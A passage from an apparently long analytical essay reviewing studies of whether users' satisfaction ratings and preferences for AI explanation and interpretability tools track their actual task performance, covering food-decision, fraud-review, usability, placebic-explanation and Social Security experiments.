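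In a third study, eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the example-based explanations and ten found them easier to understand, which matches the proxy experiment but not the decision experiment. Buçinca and colleagues think that talking made people engage more with the explanations. That is plausible, but the group was also very small and made up of different people from the online workers. Participants also tended to agree with the AI's mistakes more when it showed examples, the opposite of the online result, although many said that examples made mistakes easier to spot.

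### Which explanation was better?

The claim that people preferred the worse design depends on which measure of performance one uses. Since the AI was right about three quarters of the plates, overall accuracy with each type was roughly

example-based: 0.75 × 78% + 0.25 × 63% ≈ 74%

rule-based: 0.75 × 81% + 0.25 × 48% ≈ 73%

Buçinca and colleagues found that people preferred the design with which they caught fewer errors, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of design.

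Error detection is still worth measuring. Someone who accepted every recommendation without looking at the food would have been right 75% of the time, slightly more often than the participants were. We can't learn much about explanations from a measure on which blind copying does that well. But how much the errors matter depends on how often the AI makes them. If we take the averages at face value and assume that people would behave the same way with a different AI, they would do equally well with either design when the AI is wrong one time in six. They would do better with examples if the AI were less reliable than that, and with ingredient lists if it were more reliable.

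The case against proxy tasks also needs some care. Prediction scores were the same for both designs, so they did not reveal the difference in error detection, but they did not favour the wrong design either. Preferences reversed between the two groups, but people in the proxy task preferred examples, which helped the other group catch errors. A team that chose by those preferences would have picked the better design for catching errors, but only by luck.

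The proxy task in this study also seems to have been weak. Participants knew the true fat content, so anyone who ignored the explanations and assumed that the AI was always right would have predicted 75% of its decisions correctly, but participants averaged 64%. Either the explanations misled people or many of them were not paying close attention, and a better test of prediction might have distinguished the two designs. The experiments also differed in that participants in the decision task earned $5 instead of $2 and saw slightly different wording in their explanations.

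Even so, the result on ratings is evidence, because it concerns whether ratings and performance agree across tools. The same people used both designs, rated one higher, and caught more errors with the other. But two designs provide only one comparison, and in the study's second comparison, between having explanations and not having them, ratings and performance agreed. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more, found it more helpful and made more accurate decisions (74% against 68%), so relying on ratings would have led to the right choice about whether to include explanations.

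The study's implications for someone using an interpretability tool at work are less clear. The AI was simulated, the task took about ten minutes, and participants had little knowledge with which to judge the AI's advice. Those without the AI got 46% of the yes-or-no questions right, no better than guessing. Participants also had no meal of their own at stake. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), people with no stake or experience in a task put in less effort and do not behave as the intended users would. The task that Buçinca and colleagues call "actual" is very different from an engineer spending an afternoon with an activation grid.

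### When the performance measure is wrong

Defenders of satisfaction can use the food experiments to support their own view. If accuracy on a proxy task can miss what matters, performance measures need validating just as ratings do, and nobody can dismiss ratings merely because they conflict with a test score. This is the most serious objection to the strict view, and it applies even to experts doing their own jobs.

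*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier experiment on credit card fraud with the same three professional analysts. The analysts reviewed online orders that a model had scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. They saw the model's score for each order, sometimes with an explanation of it from LIME or one of two similar methods.

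In the earlier experiment, half of the orders were fraudulent, and the researchers found that explanations increased the share of correct decisions. But only about 15% of the orders that analysts normally review are fraudulent, and Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer about $300, including fees and later consequences, while blocking a legitimate one costs about $80. In their own experiment, they used the 15% rate, let analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague as they would at work, and measured lost revenue.

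The benefit disappeared, and with 500 orders in each condition, none of the three explanation methods significantly reduced lost revenue compared with showing the score alone. Analysts took 51 seconds per order with the score alone and between 58 and 67 seconds with explanations. But they said they were sure of their decisions 36% of the time with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

Analysts were most accurate with LIME, at 83.2%, but they also lost the most revenue with it, at 11.6% of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the score alone, accuracy was 82.2% and the loss was 8.9%. These differences were not significant, but higher accuracy can easily accompany a larger loss. Someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. If fraudulent and honest orders were equally large on average, that person would lose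 about 13% of the possible revenue, more than the analysts did in any condition.

The study has its own weaknesses. It had only three analysts, and they went through the conditions in stages, so practice may have affected the results. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change removed the benefit. They also estimated the cost of each mistake partly from conversations with the analysts after the experiment.

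The objection shows that a researcher can't make an evaluation valid just by counting right answers, but I don't think it does much to support using satisfaction ratings instead.

Researchers found the faults in both the prediction task and the accuracy score by comparing them with something closer to the actual work. They could then identify specific problems, such as an unrealistic fraud rate, and correct them. The analysts' confidence would not have revealed such problems, since it rose while revenue did not improve. People usually discover that a rating is misleading only when someone measures performance.

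This reply works where people can say what doing the job better would mean. It is weaker for open-ended exploration, where they often can't.

Proxy tasks remain in use despite these criticisms. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) tests understanding by having people predict an AI's output and change an input to get a different output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also uses prediction. It concedes that success may not carry over to joint decisions, but defends prediction as a minimal requirement, because an explanation that doesn't help people predict the AI in a controlled setting is unlikely to help them in practice.

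Amarasinghe and colleagues doubt that being able to predict a model's output is either necessary or sufficient for making good decisions with it. Whether it matters depends largely on the user's job. A fraud analyst might benefit from a highlighted delivery address without being able to predict the model's score. An engineer who wants to know when a model will fail has to predict its behavior, so prediction is more convincing as a minimal requirement for her work.

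Researchers who study model internals have also moved towards measurable tasks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to measuring progress on proxy tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents these as tasks that his team can test on today's models. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* endorses the change but warns of Goodhart's law, by which a measure tends to become less informative once people optimise for it. This could happen with prediction tasks, where a tool that simply printed the model's answer would earn a perfect score without explaining anything.

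### What a good performance task needs

Amarasinghe and colleagues say an evaluation needs a real task with a measure that reflects its purpose, data from the setting where people will use the tool, users who do the work, and a design that isolates the explanation's effect. They criticise a study that didn't isolate this effect. Anaesthetists in the study did better with a model and its explanations than with neither, but the model's predictions alone might have produced the whole improvement.

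Even comparing task performance with and without explanations is sometimes not enough to judge a tool. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Heatmaps from LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. Without the random heatmaps, researchers might have credited the full 10 points to LIME's choice of words.

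Participants also need enough information to make a good decision. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can blame poor performance on bias only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the right choice from what participants were told. Of 39 studies that claimed to find biased behaviour, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. If researchers don't tell participants how often an AI is wrong, for example, it's hard to say how much the participants should have trusted it.

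The task must also leave room for improvement. Guo and colleagues measure this by imagining an ideal user who knows exactly how the available information relates to the right answer:

room for improvement = ideal user's score with the information − ideal user's score without it

Suppose 90 of 100 outputs are sound. A developer who calls all of them sound scores 90%. If an ideal user who studied each case could reach only 92%, a tool that adds one point has achieved half of the possible gain, and a tool that adds nothing may have failed because the task was unsuitable. Guo and colleagues found something similar in an experiment on the sentiment of product reviews. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and 1 points and offered little information beyond people's own judgements.

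They also applied the method to model internals. They trained two models, one on data with toxic comments and one on data without them, and asked users to tell which was which. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into separate features. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, yet showing users five raised their accuracy by only 4 points, which suggests that they missed much of what the tool displayed. But the users were simulated by a language model, so the experiment shows how to build such a test and provides little evidence about how people would do.

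When researchers plant a fault in this way, they know the correct diagnosis, which they normally don't. A team comparing two tools could plant several faults in different models, have each engineer use one tool on some models and the other tool on the rest, and count correct diagnoses and false alarms. The team would still have to check that planted faults resemble the ones that arise by accident.

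Researchers are far from agreeing on a standard procedure. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, where one speaker had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations across 160 publications. The report is vague "on purpose" about how to measure joint human and AI performance, because this depends so much on the task. When people use explanations to improve a model, performance means the quality of the improved model, and user satisfaction is less relevant. For auditing, the report puts tested understanding and the accuracy of the explanation first and calls joint performance irrelevant. Its disagreement with Guo and colleagues is partly about what "performance" means, since they would include a correct audit verdict.

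The seminar's sample studies show that much remains undecided. In one, medical experts correct a model that misclassifies 3 of 20 images, and the seminar's participants could not settle whether to tell the experts its real accuracy or a fixed figure such as 95%. The choice matters a great deal by Hullman and colleagues' standard, because the model is correct on 85% of these images. An expert who was told 95% and deferred to the model too often would have been misinformed rather than biased.

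Another group planned a test of whether explanations help people judge the fairness of a hiring system. They listed tested understanding among their measures, but in the task they described, participants would look at the interface and fill in a questionnaire about how well it does its job. Judgments of fairness often can't be checked against a correct answer. In lending, for example, nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, according to the report.

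## Whether people prefer the interfaces they work fastest and most accurately with

The food experiments compared only two types of explanation, too few to show whether ratings usually favour the better tool. Usability researchers have much more data, from decades of timing people on ordinary software, counting their mistakes and asking what they thought of it. Most of these people were doing tasks like filing expense reports or clicking on targets, so the results may not apply to someone reading an activation grid. But if ratings are a poor guide to performance even when people can usually see whether they succeeded, it's hard to trust them for tasks where people can't.

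### What the usability studies found

The best-known favourable estimate comes from *Measuring usability* (Nielsen and Levy, 1994), which reviewed 57 published studies to see whether people preferred the interface they performed better with. *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) reports that they did in about three quarters of cases. *First Rule of Usability* (Nielsen, 2001) gives a correlation of 0.44 between performance and preference across 113 pairs of interfaces, each pair designed for the same task. Nielsen later found a correlation of 0.53 for websites.

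In 2000, Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk analysed one experiment and a selection of papers from CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. Hornbæk and Law report that the team, by contrast, found no correlation between effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, and advised researchers to measure all three.

Published papers rarely report how their measures correlate, so Hornbæk and Law then asked for the raw data behind 386 papers published between 2003 and 2005, and obtained 73 usable datasets. Where possible, they paired each person's result on a task with their rating of that task. Researchers often ask about satisfaction only once per interface, so for those studies they used each person's average performance with the interface. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.16 with effectiveness (39 studies) and 0.20 with efficiency (45 studies).

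People's preferences matched their performance a little more closely. In the studies that recorded preferences, people were about 20% faster with the interfaces they preferred, and their error rate was about 13% with those interfaces, compared with 18% with the others.

Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, examined whether the relationship between satisfaction and performance in published studies also holds in the usability tests that companies run but rarely publish. They collected 97 datasets from 90 tests, with 2,286 users in total and a median of 10 per test. Some tests asked users to rate each task straight after doing it, and others asked for one rating of the product at the end. The task ratings correlated with performance much more strongly than the product ratings did.

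The table gives every correlation as positive when better ratings go with better performance. Shared variance is the square of the correlation.

| Source | What the correlation compares | Level of calculation | r | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Levy | Preference and performance | Pairs of interfaces | 0.44 | 19% |
| Hornbæk and Law | Satisfaction and effectiveness | Individuals, by task or interface | 0.16 | 3% |
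| Hornbæk and Law | Satisfaction and efficiency | Individuals, by task or interface | 0.20 | 4% |
| Hornbæk and Law | Preference and speed | Individuals, by task or interface | 0.31 | 10% |
| Hornbæk and Law | Preference and few errors | Individuals, by task or interface | 0.24 | 6% |
| Sauro and Lewis | Rating after each task, and completing it | Average over seven levels | 0.51 | 26% |
| Sauro and Lewis | Rating after each task, and speed | Average over seven levels | 0.47 | 22% |
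| Sauro and Lewis | Rating after each task, and few errors | Average over seven levels | 0.44 | 19% |
| Sauro and Lewis | Rating at the end, and completing tasks | Each person's averages | 0.24 | 6% |
| Sauro and Lewis | Rating at the end, and speed | Each person's averages | 0.25 | 6% |
| Sauro and Lewis | Rating at the end, and few errors | Each person's averages | 0.16 | 3% |

### Why the estimates differ

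Much of the disagreement between the two larger studies comes from when users gave their ratings. Hornbæk and Law's satisfaction data came mostly from questionnaires that people filled in once or twice per study. When Sauro and Lewis used ratings from the end of the test, their results were close to Hornbæk and Law's. The correlation between satisfaction and speed was 0.25 in Sauro and Lewis's data and 0.15 in Hornbæk and Law's. For errors, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.20. Both pairs had overlapping margins of error.

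Sauro and Lewis suggest that ratings given after a single task and ratings given at the end of a test reflect different things. A question about a task the user has just finished might ask whether she was satisfied with how long it took. Her answers at the end of the test may also reflect the brand, her past use of the product, or a first or last task that went unusually badly. A team that gives colleagues one questionnaire after an afternoon with a tool should therefore expect correlations nearer the lower figures.

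The two studies also covered different tasks. Sauro and Lewis mostly had short office tasks with a clear end, and 98% of their datasets recorded whether people completed them, compared with 21% of Hornbæk and Law's. Hornbæk and Law's tasks ranged from pointing with a mouse to editing code and writing privacy rules. Users' backgrounds may also matter. Hornbæk and Law report that Kissel (1995), in *The Effect of Computer Experience on Subjective and Objective Software Usability Measures*, found a weak relation between opinion and performance that varied with users' computer experience.

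The level of calculation matters because averaging removes some of the noise. Suppose ratings and test scores both reflect a real difference between tools, plus individual quirks whose variance is nine times as large. If the quirks in people's ratings have nothing to do with the quirks in their scores, the correlation across individuals is

1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10.

Now suppose that 20 people try each tool and we correlate the tools' average ratings with their average scores. Averaging divides the variance of the quirks by 20, which leaves 0.45, so the correlation is

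1 / (1 + 0.45) ≈ 0.69.

Sauro and Lewis's data show a milder version of this. The correlation between ratings and completion was 0.42 across people doing the same task, but 0.68 across the averages for different tasks.

The low correlations in Hornbæk and Law's study don't prove that average ratings would rank tools in the wrong order. They are compatible with Nielsen and Levy's higher figure, which compares interfaces. But a preference that nearly all users share, such as for a clean layout, would still affect the average ratings, because averaging only removes preferences that differ from person to person.

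Sauro and Lewis's high correlations also give weaker support for choosing tools by ratings than they seem to, because only four of the 90 tests compared products. In the rest, everyone used the same product. The correlations therefore show mainly that people give lower ratings when they struggle, and that tasks that go badly get lower ratings than tasks that go well. These findings help a designer decide which part of a product to fix, but they don't show whether people would rate a better product higher.

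Nielsen and Levy's estimate is therefore the most relevant to a team with two tools, although it is the oldest and least detailed. They could not apply the usual methods for combining studies because the papers they used left out so many statistics. Research Collective's *performance vs preference*, a consultancy's blog post, describes a larger comparison by the Nielsen Norman Group in 2012, covering 298 websites, applications and intranets. Satisfaction again tended to rise with performance, with many exceptions. But these products did different jobs, and some jobs may have been easier than others, which could explain part of the pattern.

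Usability researchers still disagree about what such correlations mean. *Is the Report of the Death of the Construct of Usability* takes Sauro and Lewis's results as evidence that usability is a single quality with an objective and a subjective side. *Shaking the usability tree* cites the same study, along with others, as evidence that the relation between effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction is weak and unstable. Even if the first interpretation is right, a team would have reason to measure both sides, because Sauro and Lewis found that completion, speed and errors varied together as one group and the two kinds of rating as another.

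### Choosing between two tools

Nielsen and Levy found a correlation of 0.44 between performance and preference, so the two share about 19% of their variance (0.44² ≈ 0.19). The remaining 81% comes from other factors that affect either measure, including looks, familiarity and chance.

Shared variance makes the relation sound almost useless, but a team only has to pick the better of two tools. If the gaps between interfaces in performance and preference follow a bell curve and neither interface has a head start, the chance that the preferred one is also the better one is

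1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

which is about 65% for r = 0.44. Nielsen and Levy's direct count was higher, at about three quarters. One possible reason is that published studies often compare a new design with an old one, and the new one may be both better and more popular. So preference does better than a coin toss, but somewhere between a quarter and a third of the choices would be wrong.

A larger gap in preference is stronger evidence that the preferred tool performs better, provided that enough people took part to rule out chance. On the same assumptions, if preference favours tool A by one standard deviation, A's expected advantage in performance is only 0.44 standard deviations, and the probability that A performs better is about 69%. If the gap is two standard deviations, the probability rises to about 84%.

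Odds like these may be good enough for choosing between two word processors, because picking the worse one does little harm. They are less reassuring when the tool is supposed to catch faults in a model. Despite his favourable figures, Nielsen advises designers to watch what people do and not to believe what they say they do. He also thinks preferences are worth collecting only after people have used a design. For example, he says users always like the idea of drop-down menus but often find them confusing in practice.

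### Speed without accuracy

A person's overall performance can improve because she works faster, makes fewer mistakes, or both. If users cared mainly about speed, their ratings would be a poor measure of their accuracy.

The usability data show no clear difference between how closely people's judgments follow speed and how closely they follow accuracy. In Hornbæk and Law's study, preference correlated slightly more with speed (0.31) than with accuracy (0.24), while satisfaction ratings correlated slightly more with accuracy (0.20) than with speed (0.15). The margins of error are too wide for either difference to mean much. Sauro and Lewis's task ratings also followed speed and errors about equally.

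But speed and accuracy go together in ordinary software because mistakes can slow people down. Someone who opens the wrong menu has to go back and try another, so she loses time and knows that she made a mistake. Hornbæk and Law call these errors along the way and distinguish them from errors in the outcome, such as a new bug introduced while editing code. Avoiding errors along the way had a correlation of 0.44 with efficiency, compared with only 0.16 for avoiding errors in the outcome. Sauro and Lewis add that people may not know about errors in the outcome, so those errors wouldn't affect their ratings.

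A wrong diagnosis of a model is an error in the outcome. A developer who blames the wrong layer for a fault gets no error message, and she may even have saved an hour by jumping to that conclusion. Users rating an interpretability tool are therefore least likely to notice the mistakes that matter most in their work.

In a dataset that Sauro and Lewis print to show their method, some people who failed a task rated it the same as people who completed it in about the same time. Eight people attempted the task and rated it on a scale that ran to 7. Two of them gave it a 4, although one had completed it in 60 seconds and the other had failed it in 66. Two others spent 78 seconds each and both gave it 2.33, although only one of them had succeeded. On average, the four who failed rated the task lower (2.75) than the four who succeeded (3.58). Eight people are too few to support a general claim.

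People's judgements of their own performance may not track their real performance much better than their judgements of the interface do. In six of Hornbæk and Law's studies, participants estimated their accuracy, and the correlation with their real accuracy averaged 0.22. In five studies, they judged how fast they had worked, and the correlation with measured time averaged 0.30. Neither average was distinguishable from zero, though with so few studies a moderate relation is still possible. If users can't tell how well they did, they can't rate a tool more highly for improving their performance.

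A tool can be popular because it is quick, even if it makes its users less accurate. Suppose a developer has 100 outputs to check. With a tool that gives a one-sentence summary of why the model produced each output, she spends 20 seconds on each and judges 85 correctly. With an activation grid, she spends 60 seconds on each and judges 88 correctly. The grid takes her 67 minutes longer, and she judges three more outputs correctly. When she rates the tools, she will remember the extra hour, but she won't know about the three extra correct answers unless someone tells her.

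Preferring the summary might still be sensible. Finding the three missed outputs is probably worth an hour if they contain dangerous medical advice, but not if they contain spelling mistakes. We can't tell from her rating whether her preference is sensible, because she gives it without knowing what she missed.

People don't always prefer the faster option. Schuff and colleagues cite a study in which users preferred a slower method of entering data as long as it was no more than 20% slower than the alternative, apparently because they liked something else about it. A pleasant or undemanding tool could therefore get higher ratings even if people were slower and less accurate with it.

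Research Collective tested two versions of a report that presented scores with charts, much as an interpretability display might. Everyone preferred the second version for its looks and its type of chart, but nobody could correctly explain what it showed. This is an anecdote, and Research Collective doesn't report the number of users or a result for the first version, so we can't tell whether the first version was any easier to understand. Still, the users' unanimous preference for the second version was no evidence that they understood it.

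### Explanations that take more effort

Two closely related studies from before chatbots became common tested the effects of making explanations more complex. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage and colleagues (2019) ran six experiments in which people answered questions using an explanation. They varied the number of lines, the number of terms in a line, how often variables recurred, and how many new concepts the explanation introduced. They measured satisfaction by whether people found the task easy, so their measure is a rating of difficulty.

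New concepts slowed people down the most, by around 20 seconds, while greater length added around 10. Repeating variables had no significant effect. These times come only from people who answered correctly, so the delays reflect the extra time people needed to get the right answer.

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports three earlier experiments of this kind. As explanations became more complex, people took longer and rated the task as harder, but their accuracy changed little. Accuracy tended to fall with longer explanations and repeated variables, and may have risen slightly with new concepts. People seem to have coped with harder explanations by spending more time on them.

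The ratings only roughly matched how long people took. New concepts slowed people down significantly in both of the study's settings but lowered ratings significantly in only one. People were faster, and found the task easier, when the explanation left the new concepts implicit instead of defining them separately.

In these experiments, a team that chose the explanations people found easiest would have saved time and lost little or no accuracy. This is good evidence that ratings are a guide to speed. But it doesn't show that easy explanations are safe to prefer in general, because the researchers could simplify theirs without making them less true. An explanation of a real model is sometimes short because it leaves out part of what the model relied on. Readers would find it easy and might answer questions about its text correctly, but they would know less about the model.

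The participants also had to use the explanation to answer. When people can accept an AI's advice instead, as in the food experiments, a less demanding design may make them less accurate. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features meant to prevent this by pushing people to think analytically about a recommendation. For example, users might have to give their own answer before they see the AI's.

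Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs requiring more effort from users significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing people an explanation next to the recommendation. They also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and preferred it. The effort that made people less likely to accept a wrong answer seems to have made the system less attractive to them.

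This trade-off is stronger evidence against ratings than a low correlation would be. A correlation near zero would mean that choosing by preference is no better than chance, while a trade-off means that people tend to prefer the design they perform worse with. In the food experiments, too, people who made the decisions preferred the explanations with which they caught fewer of the AI's errors. A team that compares an ordinary display with one that makes users stop and think should therefore expect the second to get lower ratings, even if it works better.

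Low ratings don't show that an interface works well. An interface can be tiring because it makes people think about the right things or because its labels are hard to read, and users may dislike both equally. Performance also depends on more than reducing overreliance, since people who become more suspicious may start to reject good advice too. Telling these cases apart requires a test with both correct and incorrect recommendations.

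The benefits of forced thinking were also largest for people with a high need for cognition, meaning people who enjoy effortful thinking. Researchers who build activation grids probably include a higher share of such people than the general public does. If they test a demanding tool on one another, they may find a larger benefit than the eventual users would get. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos want further research on how much forcing to apply and when, because the right amount may differ from person to person.

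The interfaces in these experiments are at least five years old, and people may treat advice from a current language model differently. But the gap between opinion and performance also appeared with the heatmaps in the 2026 study by Schuff and colleagues, where participants had no recommendation to accept.

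## Whether users can tell a useful explanation from an empty one

Ratings that follow performance only loosely might still reflect large differences in explanation quality. One direct test is to remove an explanation's content but keep its form. If ratings measure quality, they should fall. Researchers call the stripped version a placebic explanation because it reads like an explanation but gives the user no new information.

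With a third group that gets no explanation at all, they can separate two effects:

effect of content = average rating with real explanations − average rating with placebic ones

effect of presence = average rating with placebic explanations − average rating with none

If ratings track quality, they should depend clearly on what an explanation contains and only a little on whether one is present. A questionnaire could meet this standard and still fail to rank two tools that both provide something useful, since that is a finer distinction. But a questionnaire that doesn't separate useful explanations from empty ones is unlikely to rank those tools correctly.

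### Reasons without content

The idea comes from an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues ran at a library photocopier in 1978. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes it. A researcher approached 120 people who were about to use the machine and asked to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which applies to everyone waiting to use a photocopier.

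The small size of the favour seems to matter. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) note in *Beyond Satisfaction* that people accepted less informative excuses for smaller inconveniences. Langer's group thought that people weigh a reason carefully only when something prompts them to. An engineer looking for a dangerous fault has more cause to read closely than someone waiting to copy a page.

Eiband and colleagues tried the same thing with software. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations. Ten read placebic explanations, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten read that the algorithm used the details to work out her calorie needs and nutritional values, and they also saw how certain each recommendation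 was.

Everyone then rated eight statements about trust and understanding from 1 to 5. The median answer in the placebic group was 4 on all eight. With real explanations, it was 4 on six and 5 on the other two. Eight of the ten people with placebic explanations agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, although the app had told them nothing about it. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

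Eiband and colleagues sensibly ran no significance tests, since each group had only ten people. The real explanations were also rather thin, and the app had no working algorithm to explain, so the two versions may have scored similarly partly because they differed little. The study measured trust, and someone can trust an app without being satisfied with its explanations.

Other experiments have found that users do react to what an explanation contains. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people using an image classifier significantly underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. Shymanski and colleagues also cite a study by Bingjie Liu in which placebic explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them.

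People may notice a bad explanation when it conflicts with something they can check, which would reconcile these results. Anyone can see that a highlighted patch of sky has nothing to do with the dog in a photograph. But a sentence that repeats what users already know doesn't conflict with anything, so they may not notice that it is empty. Users of an activation grid may be worse off than either group, because they can't tell by eye whether a dark cell is in the right place.

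### A test with pension decisions

Shymanski and colleagues ran the most direct test of satisfaction. They asked 189 people online to choose the ages at which individuals and couples should start claiming US Social Security to collect the most money, a task few of the participants knew how to do. Each scenario listed marital status, current age, lifespan and the amount on which the government bases the pension. A public online calculator supplied the right answers.

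Participants first practised on ten scenarios. After each answer, everyone saw the best ages and their own errors in years. One group of 63 saw nothing more, and two other groups of 63 also got a message from an "AI agent". For a single person who should wait until 70, the placebic message was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual", which repeated what the screen had just shown. The useful message, which the researchers call actionable, pointed out that this person would live a long time and should therefore file late to get larger monthly payments. Participants could apply that reasoning to the next case.

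Everyone then took a test of ten new scenarios without explanations, and earned a bonus that shrank with each year of error. The average error was 2.87 years in the group without explanations, 3.05 with placebic explanations and 2.52 with actionable ones. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with up to nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the p-values for each pair of groups on the three measures shared by all groups.

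| Comparison | Test error | Bonus | Satisfaction with the practice section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable and placebic | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.45 |
| Actionable and none | 0.073 | 0.036 | 0.081 |
| Placebic and none | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

People learned nothing measurable from the placebic explanations. Actionable explanations clearly worked better than placebic ones, but the evidence that they worked better than no explanation is weaker than the paper's abstract implies, because the difference was significant for bonuses but not for errors. Part of the gap between actionable and placebic explanations comes from the placebic group doing slightly worse than the group with no explanation, which may be chance.

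The central finding is that the two groups given explanations, the only ones that rated their satisfaction with the agent, gave similar ratings. Small studies often miss real differences, so simply failing to find one would have proved little. Shymanski and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen limit. With the limit set at half a point on the seven-point scale, the result was significant (p = 0.048).

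The two groups' ratings only just passed the equivalence test, and would have failed with a limit of 0.4 points. The printed statistics imply that the ratings differed by about 0.06 points, but the uncertainty around that figure reaches almost half a point. The result is still informative, because half a point is about a third of a standard deviation on this scale, while the gap in test error between the same two groups was about 0.6 standard deviations. If people did prefer the better explanations, the preference was probably smaller than the benefit.

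Two of the three statements in the agent score are about enjoying the agent and the collaboration, and people can enjoy working with an agent that doesn't help them. Participants also rated explanatory power, meaning whether the explanations had helped them understand the scenarios and solve later ones. The actionable group's ratings were higher by about 0.3 standard deviations. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09), but a study of this size would miss a real difference that large more often than not. The study did not show that the groups were equivalent either. More pointed questions might therefore have separated the good explanations from the empty ones, as Schuff and colleagues would expect, but the experiment was too small to tell.

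Shymanski and colleagues expected the group given placebic (empty) explanations to be more satisfied with the practice section than the group given none, but found no significant difference. This suggests that the mere presence of an explanation does not raise ratings. It is only weak evidence in favour of ratings, because the score covers the practice section as a whole.

Two of the three scores were correlated with performance. People who were more satisfied with the practice section made smaller errors in the test (r = −0.39), as did those who rated the explanations as more powerful (r = −0.32). Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (r = −0.07). The first correlation is larger than most of those from ordinary software, but people rated how well the practice section had prepared them after seeing their error and bonus for every test answer, so they were partly reporting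 their own scores. The correlation also compares users, while a team choosing between the two sets of explanations would need to know whether the set that users find more satisfying also leads to smaller errors.

The task also differs from interpreting a model. The researchers wrote the actionable messages by hand, and the messages taught people about pension rules. Shymanski and colleagues think their findings apply most to software that teaches. In an earlier experiment with chess puzzles, they also found that people did better on tests after actionable explanations than after placebic ones.

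### Ratings of explanations that differ in usefulness

Few teams have to choose between a working tool and an empty one. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared five methods that all give real information about a model. They were LIME; Anchor, which gives a rule under which the model will very probably keep its answer; Prototype, which shows a similar case; Decision Boundary, which changes the input step by step until the model's answer flips; and Composite, which combines the other four.

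One study tested 32 students who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Students predicted each model's output before and after seeing explanations. Half of the tests used new inputs, and the other half used altered versions of inputs the students could see. Half of the models' outputs were wrong, so students couldn't do well by simply giving the true answer. Students also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

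| Method | Rating, reviews | Change in accuracy, reviews (points) | Rating, census | Change in accuracy, census (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision Boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

The only statistically significant change in the table is LIME's 11-point gain on census data. LIME also had the highest rating there, so a team that chose by ratings would have chosen well. The team would also have chosen LIME for film reviews, where three other methods helped more, though the differences are well within the margin of error. Composite got high ratings in both cases but barely helped with the census data.

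Across the five methods, the correlation between average rating and change in accuracy is about 0.50 for reviews and 0.54 for census data, close to the 0.44 that Nielsen and Levy found for pairs of ordinary interfaces. But with only five methods, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and each change in accuracy has a margin of error of roughly nine points or more. We therefore can't tell from the table whether ratings are quite a good guide to changes in accuracy or no guide at all.

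Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict the altered input correctly. For reviews, they estimate that a rating of 5 instead of 4 goes with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. For census data, the range is −2.6 to +5.3. They write that they "have not shown that there is no association", though people often cite the result as proof that ratings are useless. The data can't exclude an increase of five points for every step on the scale, which would make ratings very useful. A correct answer is also a noisy sign that an explanation helped, because students got 63% of these questions right before they saw any explanation.

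One of their examples shows how an explanation can look informative without being helpful. The model classified this review as positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." Anchor's only rule was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict whether the model would still call the review positive after "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and a few other words changed. The rule applies only to reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it couldn't help them predict the result for the altered version. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right, and no method improved on students' accuracy without help.

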